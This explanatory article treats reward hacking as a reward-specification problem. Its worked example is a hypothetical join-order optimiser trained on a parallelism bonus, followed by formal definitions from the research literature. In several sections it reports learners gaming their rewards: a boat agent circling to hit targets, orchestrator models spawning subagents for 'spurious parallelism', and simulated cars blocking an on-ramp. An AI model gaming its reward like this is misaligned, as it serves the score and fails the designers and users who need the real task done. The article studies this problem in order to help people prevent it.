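# Reward hacking as a specification problem: how an incomplete reward function leads learners to optimise the wrong objective

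## What is a reward function, and what does a join-order optimiser do?

Reward hacking occurs when a program that learns from a numerical score finds behaviour that scores highly but does badly at the job its designer had in mind. Often the designer left something out of the scoring rule or gave it too little weight, and a program that learns only from the score cannot correct for this.

Databases are a good place to study reward hacking. To answer a query, a database often has to combine several tables, and it must choose the order. Every valid order gives the same answer, and we can measure how much work each one takes, so there is little room to argue about whether a learner did well. Following such a case requires a little reinforcement learning and database theory.

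### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner or agent, by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes the current situation, the *state*, and picks one of the available *actions*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that determines this number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*. The learner chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state.

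For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on, the actions are the directions it can move, and the reward is −1 for every step until it gets out. A 12-step run counts as better than a 30-step run because its return is −12 rather than −30.

Since both the policy and the environment can involve chance, what matters is the average, or expected, return:

J(π) = E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here π is the policy, R₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the last step, and E_π means the average over the episodes that π produces. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy beats. There may be several. (Tasks with no natural end usually count later rewards for less. Joining tables always ends after a few steps, so a plain sum will do.)

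Training pushes the policy towards a higher J. In policy gradient methods, a common family, the learner starts by choosing actions more or less at random, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The calculation uses states, actions and rewards, but not the designer's reasons for choosing those rewards. One designer may give the robot a reward of −1 per step because its battery is small, and another because people are waiting at the exit, but the two robots will get identical training. If the first designer would also prefer that the robot didn't scrape along the walls, that preference has no effect on training until someone includes it in the reward function.

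The *intended objective*, or true reward, is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the function used in training. A policy is optimal only relative to some reward function, so a learner can find the optimal policy for the proxy and still do poorly on the intended objective.

Designers often have to use a proxy because what they want takes too much time or too many resources to measure. Many proxies work well enough.

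### Joining tables

A relational database keeps its data in tables, and answering most interesting questions requires several of them. In *Are LLM agents good at join order optimization?*, Liang, Marcus and colleagues give the example of counting the movies Sony produced that starred Scarlett Johansson. Their example database has tables of actors, companies and movies. It also has a *Stars* table, which pairs actors with movies, and a *Produces* table, which pairs companies with movies.

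A *join* takes two tables and returns every pair of rows that match on some stated columns, with each pair glued together into one longer row. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoinGym*, write this as

R ⋈ S = { r ∪ s : r in R, s in S, and r and s agree on the columns to be matched }

Joining Actor to Stars on the actor's ID, for instance, gives one row for each role an actor has played, with the actor's details attached. Each join combines two tables, so a query over five tables takes four joins. As with multiplication, the database can do the joins in any order and grouping without changing the final rows.

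The work does change. Each join produces an *intermediate result*, a temporary table that feeds the next join, and its size depends heavily on what came before. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Johansson has been in 60 movies and Sony has made 4,000, that the average movie has 15 actors and two production companies, and that five movies fit both conditions. Three ways of running the query then look like this:

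| Plan | Rows after each of the four joins | Total rows |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Johansson, then look for Sony | 60, 60, 120, 5 | 245 |
| Start from Sony, then look for Johansson | 4,000, 4,000, 60,000, 5 | 68,005 |
| Build both lists separately, then match them | 60, 60, 4,000, 5 | 4,125 |

The 60,000 rows in the second plan come from attaching all 15 actors to each of Sony's 4,000 movies, and the next step discards nearly all of them. All three plans end with the same five rows, but the second handles almost 280 times as many rows as the first. The ranking could easily flip with a tiny studio and a very busy actor, so no order is best in general.

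The first two plans are *left-deep*: they add one table at a time to a single growing result. The third is *bushy*: it joins separate groups of tables independently and then joins the results. With four tables A, B, C and D, the two shapes look like this:

```
    Left-deep               Bushy

        ⋈                     ⋈
       / \                  /   \
      ⋈   D                ⋈     ⋈
     / \                  / \   / \
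    ⋈   B                A   C B   D
   / \
  A   C
```

A database with spare processors can run the two lower joins of the bushy plan at the same time, because neither uses the other's output. In the left-deep plan, each join after the first takes the previous join's output as an input.

Neither shape is inherently more efficient. In *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, Leis, Radke and colleagues measured how much efficiency a database loses by considering only certain shapes. They wrote 113 queries over real data from the Internet Movie Database, now known as the Join Order Benchmark, and used the true row counts to calculate which plan of each shape needed the least work. Plans that add one table at a time did well if the growing result could be on either side of each join. With these plans, the typical query needed no extra work, and the worst needed 1.88 times as much work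 as with the best plan of any shape.

Strictly, "left-deep" also fixes which side the growing result sits on, though textbooks disagree about what that side then does. This restriction turned out to matter much more. In a database with many indexes (structures for finding matching rows without reading a whole table), the typical strictly left-deep plan cost 1.94 times as much as the best plan and the worst cost 1,252 times as much, so some queries need a plan of another shape.

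### Why the database has to guess

Join ordering is hard because there are far too many plans for a database to try them all. For n tables there are n! left-deep plans (n choices for the first table, n − 1 for the second, and so on). Including bushy plans brings the total to (2n − 2)!/(n − 1)!, a formula that Burlakov, Gilev and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Practical Training-Free MCTS Query Optimization*. Four tables give 24 left-deep plans and 120 plans in all. Ten tables give about 3.6 million and 17.6 billion. For the hardest queries in their collection, Wang and colleagues put the number of left-deep plans above 10¹⁵ and the total above 10²³. According to Liang and colleagues, analytical queries regularly join 20 or 30 tables.

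To reduce the search, nearly all databases skip plans that pair every row of one table with every row of another, but the number of remaining plans still grows exponentially with the number of tables. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, searches exhaustively for small queries and by default switches to a randomised search once a query reaches 12 tables.

Choosing a plan at random is not practical either. Leis and colleagues drew 10,000 random plans for each query and found that even the median plan generally had a cost several orders of magnitude higher than the cheapest. Established optimisers do much better, but not reliably. *Debunking the Myth of Join Ordering* (Zhao, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern optimisers can still choose plans that run orders of magnitude slower than the best.

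The optimiser has to judge plans without running them, because running every candidate to time it would take longer than running any one of them. It first makes a *cardinality estimate*, a guess at how many rows each step will produce. A formula called the *cost model* then turns those guesses into a single figure for the whole plan. PostgreSQL's formula is a weighted sum of the disk pages that the plan reads and the data that it processes in memory.

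The guess for a join is surprisingly crude. PostgreSQL multiplies the sizes of the two tables and divides by the number of distinct values in the matching column, taking whichever table has more:

estimated rows = |T₁| × |T₂| / max(distinct values in T₁'s column, distinct values in T₂'s column)

The movie data contains 2,528,312 titles and 36,244,344 cast entries, each of which belongs to one title. For a join on the title's ID, the formula estimates 36,244,344 rows, which is correct. Errors arise when the query filters the tables first, because the formula assumes that the filters are independent. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the benchmark, mentions movies made in France and actors born in Paris. These two groups match far more often than average, so an estimator that treats them as unrelated will produce an estimate that is much too low. The errors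 compound as the plan adds joins.

These bad guesses do more damage than bad cost formulas. The same retrospective quotes Guy Lohman, who worked on query optimisation at IBM for many years, as saying that the cost model is off by 30% at most, while row estimates can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In the benchmark's original experiments, estimation errors kept roughly 10% of queries from finishing in a reasonable time. When the researchers gave PostgreSQL the true row counts and replaced its elaborate cost formula with one that mostly counts rows, queries ran 34% faster on average. All the data was in memory, so reading from disk hardly mattered, but the result suggests that the row totals in the Johansson example are a fair measure of a plan's cost.

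Users care about how long a query takes, but a conventional optimiser minimises estimated cost, which Burlakov and colleagues call "a mathematical proxy for runtime". Databases were using such proxies well before anyone added a learner to them.

### Join ordering as a learning problem

A conventional optimiser plans a query, runs it and forgets about it. If the plan was terrible, it may well choose the same plan tomorrow. That was the complaint of Marcus and Papaemmanouil (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Enumeration*, and their remedy was to recast the choice of a join order as a reinforcement learning problem. The translation is quite direct:

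- The state is the set of partial results that exist so far, along with a description of the query.
- An action joins two members of that set.
- An episode is one query, planned from start to finish.

Their example uses four tables. The episode starts in the state {A, B, C, D}. The learner joins A with C, and the state becomes {A ⋈ C, B, D}. Next it joins B with D, which leaves {A ⋈ C, B ⋈ D}. It then joins the remaining pair, and the episode ends with the bushy plan drawn above. If the second action had joined A ⋈ C with B instead, the plan would have been left-deep. A query over n tables always takes n − 1 joins, so a trained policy makes only a few choices, whereas an exhaustive search might compare billions of plans.

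The set of partial results is enough for a state because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the size of future joins depends on which tables each partial result already covers, not on how the plan built it. Transitions are also deterministic, so joining A with C always leads to the same next state. However, the learner does not have a full view of the data. No practical description of a query can include millions of rows, so two queries may look much alike to the learner and behave very differently when they run. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as only partially observable.

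This formulation has become common. *Gradient-Based Join Ordering* (2025) describes a line of work in which the best next action is the one that joins two subplans at the lowest expected cost. The word "expected" matters because a method that always takes the lowest-cost join available can end up with high-cost joins later, whereas a policy trained on the return can accept a high-cost early join if it makes the later ones small.

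The learner can receive a reward after every join, or zero until the plan is complete and then a single number. Suppose the designer sets the reward for each join to the negative of the number of rows it produces. The three plans for the Johansson query then have returns of −245, −68,005 and −4,125, so plans that produce fewer rows in total have higher returns.

The query and the database determine the states, the actions and the result of each action, but the designer chooses the reward. It could be the measured running time, the cost model's estimate, or the number of joins that can run in parallel. The same training algorithm works with any of these, but may learn a different policy for each.

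## What happens when a join-order optimiser is rewarded for parallelism?

Suppose a designer is building a learned join-order optimiser for a server with many processors, and notices that most of them sit idle while a query runs. Left-deep plans seem to be the cause, because each join waits for the one before it. So the designer decides to reward plans whose joins can run in parallel.

This case is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have published an account of a join-order optimiser trained on such a reward. A designer would have an ordinary reason to choose it, though. With one processor, the plan that needs the least work is also the fastest. When there are several, the goal is the fastest response even if the server does more work in total, according to Sybase's *Optimizing for response time versus total work*, a page from a database manual. But a reward for parallelism sets no limit on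 the extra work.

### A shop's database

The database belongs to a shop and has four tables:

- *Customers* has 100,000 rows.
- *Orders* has 1,000,000 rows, 10 for each customer.
- *Lines* has 5,000,000 rows, one for each item on an order, with five items per order.
- *Products* has 20,000 rows, and each order line refers to one of them.

The tables form a chain in which Customers match Orders, Orders match Lines, and Lines match Products. As before, a plan's cost is the total number of rows that its joins produce.

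The reward, P, is the largest number of joins in the plan that can run at the same time because none of them needs another's output. The learner receives zero until the plan is complete and then receives P, so the return for a query is P.

The first query asks for everything that 100 selected customers have bought, with the product details. Here are two ways to run it:

| Plan | Rows produced by each join | Total rows | P |
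|---|---|---|---|
| Customers-first: add Orders, then Lines, then Products | 1,000, then 5,000, then 5,000 | 11,000 | 1 |
| Bushy: join Customers with Orders and Lines with Products, then join the results | 1,000 and 5,000,000, then 5,000 | 5,006,000 | 2 |

In the customers-first plan, selecting 100 customers keeps every join small. They have 1,000 orders, those orders have 5,000 lines, and each line has one product. The bushy plan joins Lines and Products without the benefit of that selection, so the database attaches product details to all 5,000,000 lines in the shop's history, and the last join discards all but 5,000 of them.

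Running the bushy plan's first two joins at once hardly helps, because the second processor handles only the 1,000-row join. We can estimate how long a parallel plan takes by counting the rows along its *critical path*, the slowest sequence of joins that have to wait for one another. In the bushy plan, that is the 5,000,000-row join followed by the 5,000-row join, or 5,005,000 rows. The customers-first plan has a critical path of 11,000 rows, so the bushy plan takes about 455 times as long even with a second processor. But the bushy plan gets the higher reward, 2 against 1.

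A factor of 455 is large but plausible. Zhao and colleagues ran the Join Order Benchmark in DuckDB, an open-source analytical database, using random join orders on a single thread. For the query most sensitive to join order, the slowest left-deep plan took 371 times as long as the fastest. Among random bushy plans, the largest gap was a factor of 1,747. The average gaps were factors of about 30 for left-deep plans and 120 for bushy ones. In one query they examined closely, the worst left-deep order produced 179 times as many intermediate rows as the best.

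### When the designer's hunch is right

Now suppose the shop recalls 10 of its products and wants to know which of the same 100 customers bought them. The average product appears on 250 order lines, so joining Lines with the 10 recalled products gives 2,500 rows instead of 5,000,000. If purchases are spread evenly, only two or three of those rows will belong to the 100 customers.

The bushy plan now produces about 3,500 rows: 1,000 + 2,500, plus a tiny final result. The customers-first plan produces about 6,000, because it must fetch all 5,000 lines before discarding the wrong products. The advantage grows with two processors, since the bushy plan's critical path is only about 2,500 rows. The designer is right to want a bushy plan for this query.

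Real queries can behave this way too. In *How Do LLM Agents Think Through SQL Join Orders?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe a language model that proposes a join order, runs the query and uses the measurements to try again. One of their queries joins 10 tables to find actresses who voiced certain films. The model grouped the tables into people, films and companies, joined the tables within each group separately, and then joined the results. The running time fell from 6.6 seconds to 2.0.

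The group of people in that query started from a filter that kept 142 rows out of 36 million, and the model's explanation for the plan's success was that it applied the selective filters early. In the shop's database, too, the bushy plan does well on the recall query because both of its branches start from a small selection. Someone who saw a few results like these might well conclude that bushy plans are fast in themselves. P reflects the fact that there are two branches, but not how big they are.

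### One plan for every query

If the optimiser joins only tables that share a column, and we ignore which input is on the left, a chain of four tables has only five plans. The table shows the cost of each plan for both queries, with costs for the recall query rounded.

| Plan | P | Rows for the purchases query | Rows for the recall query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((Customers ⋈ Orders) ⋈ Lines) ⋈ Products | 1 | 11,000 | 6,000 |
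| ((Orders ⋈ Lines) ⋈ Customers) ⋈ Products | 1 | 5,010,000 | 5,005,000 |
| ((Orders ⋈ Lines) ⋈ Products) ⋈ Customers | 1 | 10,005,000 | 5,002,500 |
| ((Lines ⋈ Products) ⋈ Orders) ⋈ Customers | 1 | 10,005,000 | 5,000 |
| (Customers ⋈ Orders) ⋈ (Lines ⋈ Products) | 2 | 5,006,000 | 3,500 |

The costs differ between the two queries, but the values of P stay the same because P depends only on the shape of the plan. Only one of the five shapes has P = 2.

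Suppose that at the start of training, the learner chooses among the available joins with equal probability. There are three possible first joins. If it starts with Orders and Lines, it can no longer reach the bushy plan. If it starts at either end of the chain, it has two choices for the second join, one of which leads to the bushy plan. One episode in three therefore ends with a return of 2 and the rest with a return of 1, so the average return is 4/3.

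A typical policy gradient method compares each episode's return with the average. The bushy plan's return is 2/3 above average and the others are 1/3 below, so repeated updates push the bushy plan's probability towards 1. The learner then gets a return of 2 on every query, and its policy is optimal for P.

The updates are the same whether the query selects 100 customers, 10 products or nothing. Better information about the data wouldn't change this. Adding exact row counts to the state would let the learner tell the two queries apart, but it wouldn't change any plan's return.

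The harm depends on the mix of queries. Compared with always using the customers-first plan, the bushy plan saves 2,500 rows on each recall query but adds 4,995,000 rows to each purchases query. The shop would have to run 1,998 recall queries for every purchases query to break even, so the designer could be right about 99.9% of queries and the database would still do more work overall.

Good and bad bushy plans can also have the same P. If the optimiser can join unrelated tables, it can pair every selected customer with every order line (500 million rows) and, in parallel, every order with every product (20 billion rows). The final join still gives the correct answer, and P is still 2.

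Longer chains have more possible plans but offer little more protection. A chain of eight tables has 429 possible plans under the same rules, and the highest possible P is 4. Only five plans reach it, and all five start by joining the first table with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Those four joins depend only on the tables' positions in the chain, not on what the tables contain.

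### Adding the cost to the reward

An obvious response is to keep the bonus for parallelism and subtract something for cost:

R = w × P − log₁₀(cost)

The weight w determines how much parallelism counts. The logarithm keeps the cost term manageable, since costs range from thousands of rows to billions. On the purchases query, the two plans score

customers-first: w − log₁₀(11,000) = w − 4.04

bushy: 2w − log₁₀(5,006,000) = 2w − 6.70

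The bushy plan scores higher once w exceeds 2.66. Raising P by one offsets a 10ʷ-fold increase in cost, so the learner will accept ten times as many rows for one more parallel join at w = 1, and a hundred times as many at w = 2.

A designer who tested w = 1 on the purchases query would see the optimiser choose the right plan by a wide margin, but the threshold varies with the query. The next table shows results for different numbers of selected customers, with no selection on products. The last column compares critical paths on two processors, so a figure above 1 means the bushy plan is slower.

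| Customers selected | Customers-first rows | Bushy rows | Bushy scores higher if w exceeds | Bushy time ÷ customers-first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 5,006,000 | 2.66 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 5,060,000 | 1.66 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 1,100,000 | 5,600,000 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 50,000 | 5,500,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 (all) | 11,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 0 | 0.9 |

With w = 1, the learner chooses the right plan in the first two rows but the wrong one in the third, where the bushy plan takes five times as long. The cost term has removed the worst failures but left some that are harder to notice.

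Two processors can at best halve the time a plan takes, so a second parallel join can never justify more than twice the work. This limits w to log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, for these plans. Even at this weight, the learner chooses the bushy plan for 50,000 customers, although it is more than a third slower. One branch produces 500,000 rows and the other 5,000,000, so the second processor is idle most of the time, yet P is the same as if the work were evenly divided. A lower w would fix this query, but it would also bring the reward closer to cost alone.

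### Parallelism that P does not count

A database engineer would probably object to P for another reason: a server doesn't need a bushy plan to keep its processors busy. Hasan, Florescu and Valduriez (1996), in *Open Issues in Parallel Query Optimization*, distinguish three kinds of parallelism within a query:

- *Independent parallelism* runs two operations at once when neither uses the other's output.
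- *Pipelined parallelism* passes rows to the next operation as soon as the previous one produces them, so that both are running at once.
- *Partitioned parallelism* divides the data for a single operation among several processors.

P counts only independent parallelism, so the customers-first plan has P = 1 even if the database divides each of its joins among 32 processors.

Plans with P = 1 by the designer's measure can also overlap their joins. A common method, the hash join, builds a lookup table from one input and then checks the rows of the other input against it. Schneider and DeWitt (1990) point out in *Tradeoffs in Processing Complex Join Queries via Hashing in Multiprocessor Database Machines* that in a left-deep plan, the rows coming out of one join can go straight into the lookup table for the next, so two neighbouring joins are active together. The mirror-image shape, which they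 call right-deep, also has P = 1, and it lets the database build all the lookup tables at the same time if it has enough memory. In their simulations, right-deep plans were substantially faster under many conditions.

Partitioned parallelism can make database queries much faster. *Morsel-Driven Parallelism* (Leis, Boncz and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheduler for HyPer, an in-memory database. The scheduler splits the input of each operation into blocks of about 100,000 rows and gives a processor core a new block whenever it finishes one. On two standard benchmarks, using 32 cores made queries more than 30 times as fast on average.

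The designer has rewarded the one form of parallelism that Leis and colleagues deliberately left out of HyPer. Its scheduler could have run separate branches of a bushy plan at once, but a query usually has far fewer independent branches than the machine has cores, the branches rarely contain equal amounts of work, and running them together can make poorer use of the processors' cache. The purchases query is an extreme case of unequal branches, since one has 5,000 times as many rows as the other.

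Even with 32 cores, the bushy plan would be slower than the customers-first plan running on one. If the 32 cores divided every join perfectly, with no overhead, the bushy plan would still take as long as one core takes to produce 156,000 rows, which is 14 times as long as the customers-first plan. In practice the gap would be wider, because starting parallel processes and moving data between them add work.

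Many optimisers avoid the problem by planning in two phases. Hasan and colleagues describe a first phase that chooses the join order, usually by total work or a very rough estimate of response time, and a second that distributes the chosen plan over the processors. The first phase can miss an order that would suit the machine better, but its objective doesn't reward adding work just so the second phase can spread it out.

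### Rewarding busy processors

The designer might accept all this and replace P with a measure that covers every kind of parallelism. Processor *utilisation* is a natural candidate:

utilisation = time cores spend working / (number of cores × running time of the query)

The designer's original complaint was about idle processors, and a reward for parallelism fits it exactly. Low utilisation can also indicate a real problem. When Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 32 threads, some left-deep plans fed a long series of joins from a table too small to divide among all the threads, and running times became more variable.

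A plan can also raise utilisation by creating more work. As a simplification, suppose a 32-core server divides each join into blocks of up to 100,000 output rows, and every row takes the same time. In the customers-first plan for the purchases query, each join fits into one block, so one core works while 31 wait, and utilisation is 1/32, or about 3%. The bushy plan's largest join fills 50 blocks. All 32 cores take a block, then 18 of them take another, and one of the spare cores handles the small join between Customers and Orders. Utilisation over the whole query is 76%.

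| Plan | Utilisation | Running time, in rows processed by one core |
|---|---|---|
| Customers-first | 3% | 11,000 |
| Bushy | 76% | 205,000 |

The bushy plan scores about 24 times as high and takes nearly 19 times as long. Its cores are busy attaching product details to rows that the last join will discard, and the formula counts this the same as useful work.

Utilisation can be high even when several cores are doing the same job. *SkinnerMT* (Wei and Trummer, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose join orders while a query is running on many cores. In one mode, each thread tries different join orders and works towards the full result by itself, and the query ends when the first thread finishes. Much of the work is redundant, which Wei and Trummer accept because it makes running times more predictable. The threads would be just as busy if they all had terrible join orders. Wei and Trummer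 reward the learner for progress towards the query's result, so a busy thread with a bad order receives little reward.

### Parallelism bonuses for language models

Although the database example is constructed, developers do train other systems with rewards for parallelism. The closest published case is in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 is a language model that can act as an *orchestrator*: it splits a task into parts and gives them to several other models, called subagents, which work at the same time. The developers found that an orchestrator could settle into doing everything alone, so they added a bonus for creating subagents. The full reward is

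r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures success at the task, r_parallel is the bonus for creating subagents, r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete, and the two λs are weights. Like the mixed reward for joins, the formula combines a bonus for parallelism with a measure of what the designer wants.

Moonshot included r_finish to prevent a form of reward hacking it calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. A bonus for finished work would not have helped the shop, because both branches of the bushy plan finish and the last join uses the output of both. The waste comes from the size of one branch. Moonshot also reduced both weights to zero during training and limited the number of steps on the critical path, which addresses the shop's problem more directly.

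Bonuses of this kind don't always lead to hacking. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a language model that learned to split its reasoning into parallel branches, with a reward for the resulting speed-up. The developers looked for redundant branches and saw no clear evidence of them. They had capped the speed-up reward and given it a small weight, so that correct answers mattered most. They had also trained the model on good examples of parallel reasoning beforehand and limited the total length of its output, so the small weight may not fully explain the result. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a reward closer to P, based on whether the number of calls in each round reaches a threshold. Correct answers, proper formatting and efficiency earn separate rewards.

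The orchestrator that runs the most work at once does not necessarily save the most time. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, measures both. Its *parallelism rate* is the average number of subagents running at once, and its *parallelism gain* is the time the same work would take one piece after another, divided by the time it took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate.

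Gain is the more informative measure, and it shows how little the shop's second processor contributes. On the purchases query, the bushy plan has a gain of 5,006,000 / 5,005,000, or 1.0002. Gain would still make a poor reward, because it compares a plan with a slower version of itself rather than with other plans. The customers-first plan has nothing to run in parallel, so its gain is exactly 1, and a learner rewarded for gain would choose the bushy plan again.

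## When does a reward function count as failing?

The shop's learner always found the plan with the highest reward, but on the purchases query that plan was 455 times slower than it needed to be, so P was clearly a bad reward. A general definition of a bad reward is harder to write, because nearly every reward function is a proxy and many imperfect proxies work well enough.

### The highest score and the wanted behaviour

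By the simplest definition, a reward function fails when the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour the designer wanted. OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent the company trained to play the video game CoastRunners.

Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% higher than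 human players.

The simple definition correctly counts the boat's reward function as failing, but it is too strict. It would also count a reward function as failing if the boat won every race but went slightly out of its way to hit one more target, and nearly every proxy in use would fail too. The definition also considers only the highest-scoring policy, and training often stops well short of that. A learner may settle on a bad policy with a fairly high score even if the highest-scoring policy is harmless.

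A proxy isn't necessarily safe either if its values are close to the true reward in every state. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give a counterexample with three states. In a version with round numbers, the agent spends about 100 steps in a starting state, where it earns nothing, before it reaches a middle state, where it earns −1 per step. It can then move on to a goal, where it earns 20 before returning to the start. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The agent does worst if it stays in the middle state, where it averages −1 per step.

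Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of +1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Staying there earns 1 per step, while the full circuit earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step. The best policy for the proxy is now the worst for the true reward, even though the two rewards differ by only 2, in a single state. Doubling every reward, by contrast, does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

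### Can a higher score mean a worse result?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their definition on how the two rewards rank policies. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A switch between policies can still raise one return and leave the other unchanged when the proxy is unhackable. The definition doesn't refer to optimal policies because a training algorithm passes through many policies, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

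The paper's example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms that count. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

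A reward function that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic and bedroom are worth 1 and 1.5 and the kitchen is worth 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth 2.5 to the owner instead of 3.

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. The picture changes if it can leave the choice to chance. Take the reward for the attic and the bedroom, and compare two policies:

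- Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5.
- Always cleaning the kitchen and nothing else has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

The reward that seemed safe is therefore hackable too. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if at least one of them gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does, or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem includes both exceptions. Neither exception helps a designer much, because a learner can learn nothing from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true reward.

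The proof relies on a simple fact about returns:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F_π(s, a)

F_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. If later rewards are discounted, later visits are discounted in the same way. The return is a weighted sum of these visit counts, with the rewards as weights. For the robot, each visit count is the probability that it cleans a particular room.

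Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time. Raising the attic's chance by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the proxy return and takes 0.1 from the true return. A geometric argument shows why such a trade usually exists. Each reward can be represented by an arrow of length 1, pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest as the visit counts change. Call the proxy's arrow p, the true reward's arrow t, and the angle between them θ. A step in the direction p − t raises the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the true return by the same amount, unless the arrows coincide and neither return changes. Policies that use chance leave room for a small step in every direction the environment allows. A harmful step is therefore impossible only if the arrows are identical or if one reward has no arrow because its return never changes.

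The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy.

Skalse and colleagues show that with a finite set of policies, such as all those that never use chance, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They alter the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, which is allowed. For the shop's recall query, even P is unhackable over the five fixed plans, since the bushy plan has both the highest P and the lowest cost, and the other four tie on P. But the result doesn't guarantee that any particular proxy is safe, and it doesn't cover policy gradient methods, whose policies use chance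 throughout training.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition "arguably too strict". The definition treats a policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true return as a problem, even when training would almost certainly never find that policy. The paper gives the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. It also stresses that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Since nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, the label does little to identify which ones will cause trouble.

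### Doing worse than before

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. First, it should apply only to reasonable proxies. Training a learner on the true reward multiplied by −1 will produce a terrible result, but this isn't reward hacking because the negated reward is not a reasonable proxy. Second, the definition should include a threshold, because a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking. They meet both requirements by comparing the trained policy with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before its reward training.

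The proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. In symbols, the correlation is

r = E_base[ (R_proxy − mean of R_proxy) / σ_proxy × (R_true − mean of R_true) / σ_true ]

Here E_base is the average over the states and actions that the base policy produces, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward over the same states and actions. Any r above zero qualifies. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

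J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars on average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramp to keep highway traffic moving freely. A stationary car lowers the average speed by a limited amount however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the designer would not have discovered the problem by observing ordinary traffic.

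Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their settings. The table shows median results from five training runs. The units differ by row, and higher is always better.

| Setting | Proxy reward | True return of the base policy | True return after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed instead of commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
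| Insulin dosing | Puts the price of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | A smaller, less reliable model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Adds a bonus for standing where all the plants appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The base policy also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the learner for straying too far from it.

### An imperfect but useful proxy

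The cleaning robot shows how the two definitions differ. Under a careless base policy, the robot cleans each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5, and under a careful one it cleans each room nine times out of ten, for 2.7. If we treat a whole cleaning session as one action, the reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward under either base policy. A robot fully trained on that reward will clean those two rooms but may ignore the kitchen, which would give a true return of 2.

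| Rooms that the reward counts | Hackable over all stochastic policies? | Hackable relative to the careless robot? | Hackable relative to the careful robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attic only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | No | No | No |

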